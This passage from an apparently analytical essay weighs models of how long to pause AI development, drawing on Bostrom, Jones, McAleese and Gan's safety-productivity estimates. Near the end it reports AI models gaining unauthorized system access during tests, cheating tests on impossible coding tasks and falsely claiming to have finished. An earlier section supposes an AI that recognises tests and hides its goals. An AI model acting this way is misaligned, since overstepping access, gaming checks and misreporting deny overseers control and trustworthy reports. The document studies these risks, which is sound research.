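The same few pause lengths recur because they mark the ends of the model's stages. Progress drops sharply after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and these drops often make further waiting no longer worthwhile. Across all eight scenarios, 32 of the 44 recommended pauses end exactly at one of these points. If Bostrom had assumed that the burst of progress lasts three years, many of his recommended pauses would also last about three years. The model therefore supports the general claim that a pause should last as long as research on the finished system is going unusually well, but it gives little reason to prefer one year over three.

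Bostrom also lets the decision maker speed up Phase 1, the period before AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, the risk of launching today would be 20 percent, and research removes 5 percent of it a year until AGI arrives. The best plan would be to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, which would bring the launch forward by 8.7 years.

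This advice also assumes that the only harm from hurrying is losing the safety research that people would have done in the skipped years. If a rush to AGI also made developers more careless, or left governments no time to prepare, the risk at the start of the pause would be higher than he assumes. Even if the assumption holds, the advice changes when the risk is very high. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 95 percent, the best plan is to let Phase 1 proceed at its normal speed and then pause for five years.

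The best length for a pause also depends on death rates during it. If new weapons or a war doubled death rates once AGI was ready, the best pause for a finished system with an 80 percent risk would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. If anti-aging medicine cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would rise to 18 years, or to about 34 with a 1.5 percent discount rate. Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, because new treatments need long trials before they reach most people.

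### Testing during the pause

In the paper's last model, the decision maker no longer knows the risk exactly. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single test can expose a very dangerous system, but it does little to distinguish a system with a 10 percent risk, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20 percent risk, which passes eight times in ten.

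After each test result, the decision maker updates the odds and either launches or keeps working. Bostrom computes the best policy numerically and compares it with the best fixed-length pause chosen without tests. In both rows below, the system is assumed to be ready now, and only the speed of research in the five-year stage differs.

| Progress in the five-year stage | Wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
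|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

In the second row, testing slightly raises the average risk at launch. It is still worth doing because systems that keep passing can launch about two years sooner on average, which saves more life than the extra risk takes away. In the first row, a system whose true initial risk is 1 percent waits 1.4 years on average, while one at 99 percent waits 8.9 years. Somebody who knew the risk was 1 percent would launch at once, so the safe system waits only because its risk is uncertain.

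The benefits are small, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather crude tests. Researchers might also learn from real tests what to fix. But he assumes that a dangerous system is always more likely to fail than a safe one, and an AI that recognized the tests and hid its goals could pass them all. This possibility is one of Kokotajlo's main reasons for wanting more than a year or two. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

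### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism on LessWrong was about whose interests the paper counts. One commenter said the paper was as useful as advice for someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing everybody else. The commenter argued that the premises already contain the conclusion, because if only the present generation matters and only superintelligence can save it, people should gamble on superintelligence. Other critics pointed out that besides long lives, people now alive want their children to do well and humanity to continue, so a paper about their interests should include those wishes.

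In his replies, Bostrom said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible moral outlook, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He argued that governments act more as if they serve current citizens than as if they serve all possible future people equally. He also pointed to the paper's section on caring about others, saying that concern for grandchildren is a reason to wait longer and concern for aging parents is a reason to hurry, and that he thinks the two roughly cancel out. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic said practically any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if those now alive could expect happy lives.

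The critic seems right about what most people want. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it makes the paper a poor guide to policy unless a modest concern for the future would barely change the results. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and found that this changed the results a great deal. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 5 percent a year, people who count only their own years should launch after almost nine years, at a risk of 32 percent, for a life expectancy of 774 years. If they accept 696 years instead, they can wait almost 22 years, and the risk falls to 16 percent. This small sacrifice halves the risk because life expectancy changes very little for some years before and after the date that maximizes it.

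One reader asked whether anybody would agree to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. In expected life-years, this equals a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. The certain killing is arguably better, since the survivors could have descendants, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even when the expected life-years are equal. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. The reader answered that the longer waits in the later models often still leave a high risk at launch, such as the 32 percent above.

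In the model, people either die or live long, good lives. Several critics objected that a misaligned AI, or a few people controlling an obedient one, might keep others alive in conditions worse than death. Any chance of this would favor waiting for more safety work. Other critics doubted that everybody would receive the life-extending treatments.

Critics also complained about the 1,400-year figure because it looks arbitrary, but raising it barely changes the best time to launch. With 10 percent progress a year and no discounting, the risk at which to launch is 18.6 percent if survivors live 1,400 years and 19.2 percent if they live forever. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, people should wait until the risk fell to about 6 percent.

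Another objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and that preserved brains might be revived later. The paper gives results for a world with far lower death rates but does not estimate how likely that world is. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity or preservation would justify longer waits, but noted that anti-aging research has been slow and that almost nobody signs up to have their brain preserved. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which would be another reason for any pause to come late.

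One reader suspected that the launch would never come. If the calculation were repeated each year for the people then alive, they too would have 40 years left, and the result would again be a three-year wait. In the simple model this doesn't happen, because a year of research lowers the risk, so a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait. Bostrom does see a related danger in practice. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then others like them will have taken their place. His models leave out the many other ways a badly run pause could do harm.

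## Timing models that count economic growth or future generations

Bostrom's 2026 rule counts only the life expectancy of people now alive, so another year of waiting is justified only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points. If every possible future person counts as much as a person living today, the threshold is almost zero.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. It supposes that an advanced civilization could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, with ten billion people living around each of its roughly ten trillion stars. On that assumption, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

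Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose a settled supercluster would last a billion years and be equally valuable every year. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value, while raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point would gain about a hundredth. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom writes "over 10 million" because galaxies last for billions of years.

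Few people accept this conclusion literally. Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered extinction risk by one percentage point, while Bostrom's figure would justify a delay of 10 million years. One reason to refuse is that nobody can forecast the distant future reliably, so very distant benefits perhaps deserve less weight. If value counts for 1 percent less with each year of delay, a one-point reduction in risk justifies only about one year of delay, rather than 10 million. At 0.001 percent, it justifies about a thousand years. Bostrom thinks his conclusion survives some discounting, and at the lower rate safety would still come first for any pause that people seriously discuss.

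Natural disasters alone could wipe out humanity during a ten-million-year delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they carry an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that upper limit, the chance of surviving ten million years would be about 1 in 100,000. Bostrom's figure accounts for this because he means a one-percentage-point reduction in total existential risk, including risks during the delay.

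### Jones's planner

Most people also care about living standards. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction for each year it runs. Growth stops when the planner turns it off. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the planner chooses only the running time T. Expected welfare is proportional to

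e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly extinction risk, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today and u is the well-being that people get from a given level of consumption. The best plan is to keep the AI running as long as

v < g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner stops when v reaches 10. With a 2 percent risk the limit is 5, so the planner never turns the AI on.

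As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters at least as much. The curvature parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and on Jones's figures even infinite wealth would make life only about 17 percent better than the average American's is now.

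The results depend heavily on γ. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, a planner with log utility (γ = 1) runs the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total extinction risk is 4 percent. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, and the total risk is 2 percent.

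In this model, a pause that makes AI safer can raise the total risk. If safety research during a pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and γ is 2, the planner runs the AI for 5.5 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk rises from 4.4 percent to 4.8 percent. The total risk falls below its original level only after research has removed about three quarters of the yearly risk. With log utility, it keeps rising toward 63 percent as the AI gets safer. The planner is better off each time, but responds to the lower yearly risk by running the AI for longer. This is partly an artifact, since the model lets rapid growth continue for as long as the AI runs. Still, anyone who estimates that a pause would halve the risk is assuming that people won't use safer systems much more freely.

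### When AI also extends life

Jones's other model is closer to a decision about launching superintelligence. Launching the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the planner either accepts that risk or goes without AI forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and discounts the future. The table shows the largest extinction risk at which launching is still worthwhile.

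| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly changes the acceptable extinction risk, but halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter. Extra wealth adds little because well-being has a ceiling, which doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. Jones describes those years as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how long people can expect to live.

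Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case with γ at 3, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6 percent to 0.9 percent if AI doesn't raise life expectancy, but rises from 26.9 percent to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. All later generations would live longer too, and in this model a lower death rate with unchanged births also makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

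Jones's result seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument only because the two compare different things. Bostrom's delay postpones a good future, whereas Jones's planner, by declining the gamble, permanently gives up AI's benefits for every later generation as well. Jones's cutoffs therefore apply much better to a permanent ban than to a temporary pause. He acknowledges that waiting for safety work may be better, and that calculations like his apply once nobody can lower the risk any further.

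The ceiling on well-being is also open to doubt. Tom Houlden, who extended the model, repeats Trammell's point that new products may raise it, since a person with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If the ceiling rises as technology advances, the planner should tolerate more risk than the rows for γ at 2 and 3 imply. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later model of growth and extinction, shows a similar split. Its planner tolerates very little extinction risk when curvature is above the log case, however fast AI makes the economy grow, and much more when curvature is at or below it.

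### Houlden's pause

In Jones's running-time model, turning off the AI ends all growth, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends the paper in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over time instead of having it arrive at once. With almost log utility, 10 percent growth while the AI runs and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15. The change is much smaller when γ is higher, because the planner would run the AI only briefly anyway.

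Houlden then adds a six-month pause for safety work. The AI now produces 30 percent growth, and the pause lowers its yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases, the pause reduces welfare because it delays AI's benefits and the planner discounts the future. It raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. The gain can reach 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future. He also mentions losses of around 0.4 percent.

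In this model, a pause helps most when people are keenest on growth, because they would run the AI for decades and so benefit from a lower yearly risk for much longer. Someone who would run it for only a few years gains little from making each year slightly safer.

Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. In his model, a five-year pause lowered the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowered it to 0.27 percent. His original results justified a pause only when safety work was quite fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on local optima and missed better solutions. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in more cases, so the original table is not good evidence that cautious planners should skip the pause.

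This kind of error is easy to make because a long pause can be worthwhile even if a short one isn't. As the yearly risk falls, the planner wants to run the AI for longer, so each further reduction in risk protects more years. Houlden warns against taking any of the numbers too literally. He assumes the rate of safety progress, and he notes that a pause without investment in safety research is unlikely to make AI safer.

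### McAleese on the other dangers

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) ignores consumption and looks for the launch date that would minimize total existential risk. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes humanity for longer to pandemics, wars and other dangers that a safe superintelligence could prevent.

He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. For other dangers he uses Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, natural pandemics and environmental damage together add about 0.003 percent a year. Risks from new technologies other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, add about 8 percent over the century.

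McAleese states his condition in words: delay helps as long as AI risk falls by more each year than the other risks rise. If P(t) is the AI risk at a launch after t years and b is the yearly hazard from everything else, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − P(t)) × e^(−bt)

and waiting lowers it whenever

yearly fall in P > b × (1 − P)

This is Binder's condition in another form. Spreading the 8 percent evenly over the century makes b about 0.09 percent a year, so when AI risk is 50 percent, it has to fall by only 0.04 points a year for waiting to reduce total risk. McAleese expects it to fall by one point a year, about twenty times as much. Under his estimates, total risk is lowest if people wait the full fifty years until AI risk reaches zero, which cuts total risk from 50 percent to about 4 percent. Waiting would still help if research were ten times slower than he guessed.

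If progress in reducing AI risk slows over time, the best launch date comes before the risk reaches zero. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, which is one percentage point in the first year. The best launch date is then about 124 years away, when AI risk has fallen to 4 percent. McAleese also expects that there is a best date, and thinks a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise.

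He is less sure of the case for delay when he considers other new technologies, because their total risk this century is close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. But the timing of that risk matters more than the total. An 8 percent risk spread over a century is too small to justify hurrying. If all of it fell within the next three years, waiting out those years would remove 3 points of AI risk but raise total risk from 50 percent to about 51.5. Someone who fears that engineered pandemics will soon become easy to make therefore has a much stronger argument for getting safe AI quickly than the century figure suggests, provided that the AI would arrive in time and prevent them.

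### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

McAleese treats the launch of superintelligence as a single dangerous step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyze technology more generally, and their model seems to favor acceleration. If all the danger is state hazard, meaning the risk of remaining at a given level of technology, faster progress brings a safer future sooner and with less risk along the way. Under a permanent halt, any constant hazard above zero would eventually produce a catastrophe. In their example, a world that kept returning to 1924 would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century repeatedly.

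Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the future might be safer. Richer people value another unit of consumption less and their lives more, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety as the economy grows. In their model, the hazard first rises with new technology and later falls. The same diminishing value of consumption makes Jones's planner refuse risky AI.

If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, speed does not affect step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. A passage from their paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) covers the case in which this hazard grows more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation. Faster growth then adds risk, so the safest growth rate is limited, though still above zero if there is any state hazard. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they write that the safest rate is typically positive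 and "may easily be high".

Their conclusion covers an acceleration of all technology together. A pause in frontier AI holds back one technology while safety research continues, and the paper gives an example of how much that matters. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² because safety measures improve with time, t, whatever technology does. The chance of surviving forever is 37 percent if technology stays at its starting level, 14 percent if it grows like the square root of 1 + t, and zero if it grows in proportion to 1 + t.

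A pause can lower the total risk if researchers can keep improving safety by working with existing systems. If they learn mainly by building the next system, as Barnett and Belrose think, a pause mostly prolongs exposure to the current hazard.

### The verdict on two points a year

Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20 percent risk if launched today and a pause removes two points a year, so the risk would be gone after ten years. Jones did not calculate a break-even rate, but his launch model implies one if the economy keeps growing at 2 percent during the pause. Waiting pays when

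yearly fall in P > (1 − P) × (R − G) − u / W

W is the total welfare that follows a safe launch, and u is the well-being people get this year without one. R is the yearly rate, 2 percent, at which discounting and deaths reduce the value of a later launch, and G is the small yearly rise in W from ordinary growth before the launch. The table uses 10 percent AI growth for Jones.

| What counts | Yearly fall needed at 20% risk | Best wait if risk falls 2 points a year |
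|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people now alive (Bostrom's 2026 rule) | 1.9 points | 1.4 years |
| Discounted welfare, γ = 2 (Jones) | none | 10 years |
| The same, with AI halving the death rate | 0.3 points | 10 years |
| Discounted welfare, γ = 1.01, with AI halving the death rate | 0.7 points | 10 years |
| Humanity's survival (McAleese's other risks) | 0.07 points | 10 years |
| All future people equally (Bostrom 2003) | less than a ten-millionth of a point | 10 years |

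Every measure favors at least some delay. The wait in the top row is short because Bostrom's rule uses a high death rate. At the current death rate, people who count only their own life expectancy should also wait until the risk is gone. Jones's planner never needs risk to fall by more than two percentage points a year to justify waiting, because a year's delay reduces the value of a launch by at most 2 percent. That limit would be higher if the planner discounted the future much more heavily.

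Whether a weaker pause is worthwhile depends on the measure. If a pause reduced risk by only 0.1 points a year, as in Barnett's example, the present generation would do better to launch at once, and so would Jones's planner if AI halved the death rate. Someone who wanted to minimize extinction risk would still wait, though the case for waiting would be narrow on McAleese's figures.

None of these rows includes danger from AI systems already in use. If those systems carried an extinction risk of more than 2.5 percent a year during the pause, and superintelligence would end that risk, waiting a year would reduce the chance of survival by more than the two percentage points it added.

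## How much protection a month of safety research buys

Bostrom, McAleese and Houlden all had to assume how fast AI risk falls during a delay. Published views on this rate differ, with Greenblatt thinking that two well-timed years of delay could halve the risk and Barnett that even a long delay would hardly change it. The rate depends on safety productivity, or how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later systems.

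Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan mentions Amodei's view that better models now make safety researchers much more productive, but calls this "not a number a regulator can rely on". In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he therefore assumes a value and works out what follows from it.

### Gan's model

Gan models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 45 percent of that power for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The model covers the takeoff period from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which starts when AI can fully automate coding and lasts 18 months at full speed.

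Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down the danger of every later system:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.693 to S halves both kinds of hazard. More computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning, such as what a company learns from studying its released models, needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. A company that moved all its computing power into safety research would multiply that share by 20 but learn only 2.74 times as fast.

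At the usual 5 percent share, S grows by 0.0861 a month, so each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. At that rate, the hazard halves every eight months and falls by 64 percent in a year.

### From 75 percent to 40

Gan then imagines a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Safety research continues at its usual share, and the company gains no new chips. The arithmetic goes like this:

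1. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, which corresponds to a summed hazard of 1.386.
2. Twelve months of research add 1.033 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.033), or 0.356.
3. The hazard still ahead falls to 1.386 × 0.356, or 0.493.
4. Waiting adds 0.018, because the existing system stays in use during the pause.
5. The total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40 percent.

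Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's worked example, taking its 75 and 40 percent and solving for the monthly yield that connects them. The 8.3 percent is therefore not independent confirmation that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40 percent. With 60 percent in place of 40, the same equation would have given a yield of about 3.6 percent a month, and with 20 percent, about 14.5 percent.

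The AI Futures Project's 40 percent estimate was also for a different policy. It assumed a regime of monthly risk limits, under which companies would also adopt safer algorithms and withdraw misbehaving models. Gan acknowledges that treating this regime as a 12-month pause is a modelling assumption. This probably overstates how much protection a year of research provides, because it attributes the policy's whole benefit to research when part of it comes from other measures.

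Gan uses the same value in three companion papers: *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about agreements between countries. The four papers therefore count as one judgment about this value.

In the same unit, McAleese's guess that a year of research would lower the risk from 50 to 49 percent is a reduction of about 0.2 percent of the hazard a month. If Greenblatt's two-year pause halves a 30 percent risk at a steady rate, it removes about 3 percent of the hazard a month. Gan's estimate is more than twice Greenblatt's, even though Greenblatt assumes that companies spend a far larger share of their effort on safety. McAleese's figure may be lower than the others partly because it is for research in 2022, while they are for research during takeoff.

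### The same pause from lower baselines

Many people think a baseline risk of 75 percent is much too high. Gan's pause multiplies the summed hazard by 0.511/1.386, or about 0.37, and readers can apply the same factor to the summed hazard for any baseline.

| Risk without the pause | Summed hazard without | Summed hazard with | Risk with the pause | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.511 | 40% | 35 |
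| 25% | 0.288 | 0.106 | 10% | 15 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.039 | 3.8% | 6.2 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.019 | 1.9% | 3.1 |

In an appendix, Gan reruns his scenario at the three lower baselines, with the pause cutting the hazard by the same proportion. He doesn't report the risk after the pause, only how productive research must be for a regulator to promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. The required productivity is the same at every baseline because he lowers the risk limit along with the baseline, from 0.0492 a month at 75 percent to 0.0018 at 5 percent. A regulator who kept the higher limit at a low baseline would be promising much less.

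The pause removes 3.1 percentage points of risk in a year even from a 5 percent baseline, several times the 0.7 points Barnett once gave as his break-even rate. Anyone who accepts Gan's yield should therefore favor this pause at every baseline in the table, provided people comply and it does no other harm. Disagreement about how productive safety research is matters more here than disagreement about the baseline.

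But the table assumes that productivity is the same at every baseline, and I doubt many people's beliefs work that way.

People with very low and very high estimates of risk may both have reason to expect little from another year of safety research. Someone may put the risk at 5 percent because ordinary training already seems to work, which might leave little to fix. Someone else may put it at 95 percent because they expect today's methods to fail on stronger systems, even with another year of improvements.

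### If research is more or less productive

The next table uses Gan's values for the danger of each system and changes only the productivity of research. The full-speed risks in the first three rows come from Gan, and the other figures follow from his equations.

| Productivity, compared with Gan's value | Later hazard removed per month | Risk at full speed | Risk with a 12-month pause | Points removed |
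|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.1% | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| One half | 4.2% | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| The same | 8.3% | 75% | 40% | 35 |
| Double | 16% | 32% | 6% | 26 |
| Triple | 23% | 11% | 1% | 10 |

A pause reduces catastrophic risk by the most percentage points when safety research is moderately productive. Companies also do safety research without a pause, so if that research is very productive, the risk is already fairly low at full speed and a pause can remove less of it. If the research achieves little, the risk stays high even with a pause.

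Gan also tries holding the full-speed risk at 75 percent at every level of research productivity. A year's pause that moves the freed computing power into safety research then cuts the risk by 21 percentage points at a quarter of his productivity value, 35 at half and 55 at the full value. If the computing power serves customers instead, the pause cuts the risk by only 6, 8 and 12 points. Four or five points in each case come from the company resuming with more chips and spending less time at each dangerous level, rather than from research.

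### Promising a risk cap and a short delay

Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. He sets the cap at 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the last system of the takeoff period would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap, so research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At Gan's fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises. Even 0.57 does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the next system.

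In Gan's own plan, the company puts everything into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path 12 months late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and the rest stays in safety research. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. They get nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the first two years' services. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, Gan has not found a plan that works or proved that none exists.

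The 8 percent is far below the 40 percent left by the simple pause, even though this plan allows for less productive research, because the plan gives safety research much more computing power. Safety research gets all of it for a year and seven eighths afterward, compared with 5 percent under the simple pause. If research is as productive as Gan's fitted value, a version that reduces customers' services less also leaves 8 percent. That version needs seven and a half months of learning first and reduces services over five years by 4.1 percent.

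A cap on monthly risk can raise total risk if safety research is unproductive. If research were a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate, and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, a company obeying the cap would fall 52 months behind and the total risk would rise to 95 percent. The company would never exceed the monthly limit, but it would stay at or near it for years, and the risk would accumulate.

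### When a pause comes too early or too late

For a short pause, Gan calculates the hazard that each month of waiting saves as

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the summed hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current system in use. At the start of the takeoff period, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. As capability advances, less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and the current system becomes more dangerous to keep running. With the usual safety share, waiting stops paying at month 15.9 of 18. It stops at month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers, and at month 16.7 if the freed power goes to safety research.

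A pause that began after that would come too late to reduce the total risk. By Gan's formula, a year-long pause starting at month 17 would raise it from 75 percent to about 81 percent, even if the company used the freed computing power for safety research. This is because the company would spend a year with a very dangerous system, and more than half of the danger that the research could have reduced would already have passed.

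An early pause helps only if its results apply to later systems. A year-long pause at the start, with the freed capacity used for safety research, would lower the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent if all the extra knowledge still worked on later systems. If only a tenth of it did, the risk would be about 67 percent. If none of it did, the risk would be slightly above 75 percent because of the extra exposure.

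Gan compares start dates under four assumptions about how productivity changes and how much knowledge survives to the end of the takeoff period.

| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Points removed by starting at once | Points removed by starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | all | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | all | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
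| Unchanged | half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains only about 3 points. This does not contradict Greenblatt and others who want a late pause, because Gan counts months from when AI can already automate software engineering, which is about when the AI Futures Project wants aggressive slowing to begin. A pause in 2023 would have come well before month 0, so the table is not evidence for one.

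The case for a later start is stronger if takeoff is slower. With a 36-month takeoff and the last row's assumptions, the best start is month 26, and waiting until then gains about 6 points. Bostrom's assumption that research goes unusually fast once the finished system exists also favors waiting. So does any danger that continues after takeoff, which Gan's main scenario leaves out.

A risk cap can leave only a narrow window for starting a pause. With tripled productivity, half the knowledge lost and a cap of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps risk within the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final systems, and a later one starts after the company has exceeded the cap.

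### How hard alignment looked in 2026

Developers still struggle to keep their systems within set limits. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic says testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how its released products behave. They do show, however, that alignment training alone was not enough to restrain the models.

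*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects some failure rates. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29 percent of cases. These rates are evidence that much work remains, but they don't measure how quickly researchers are getting through it, because a high failure rate could be falling fast or not at all.

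### What automated researchers have achieved

The most encouraging evidence on productivity comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It examined whether AI could find ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and giving in to tricks that elicit harmful answers.

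For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small open model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Another copy of Claude checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, and the researchers threw out methods that significantly worsened the model's general abilities.

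Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising a method for the same tests. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

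Another experiment is closer to what supporters of a late pause have in mind, because it used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65 percent of the safety gap, slightly less than the 72 percent reached by the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

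The study supports the claim that a pause is more useful once AI can do some of the research. But AI speeds up safety research even without a pause, and it speeds up capability research too. According to the blogger thezvi's newsletter *AI #193* (November 2026), Anthropic has warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could speed up alignment research as much. Chen and colleagues worry that models may not, because harder failures may appear only during days of independent work and take many long runs to observe.

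### Why test scores do not give a rate

Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely and could measure. The title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the important qualifier "well-characterized". New or very rare failures have no tests, so the agents have no score to improve.

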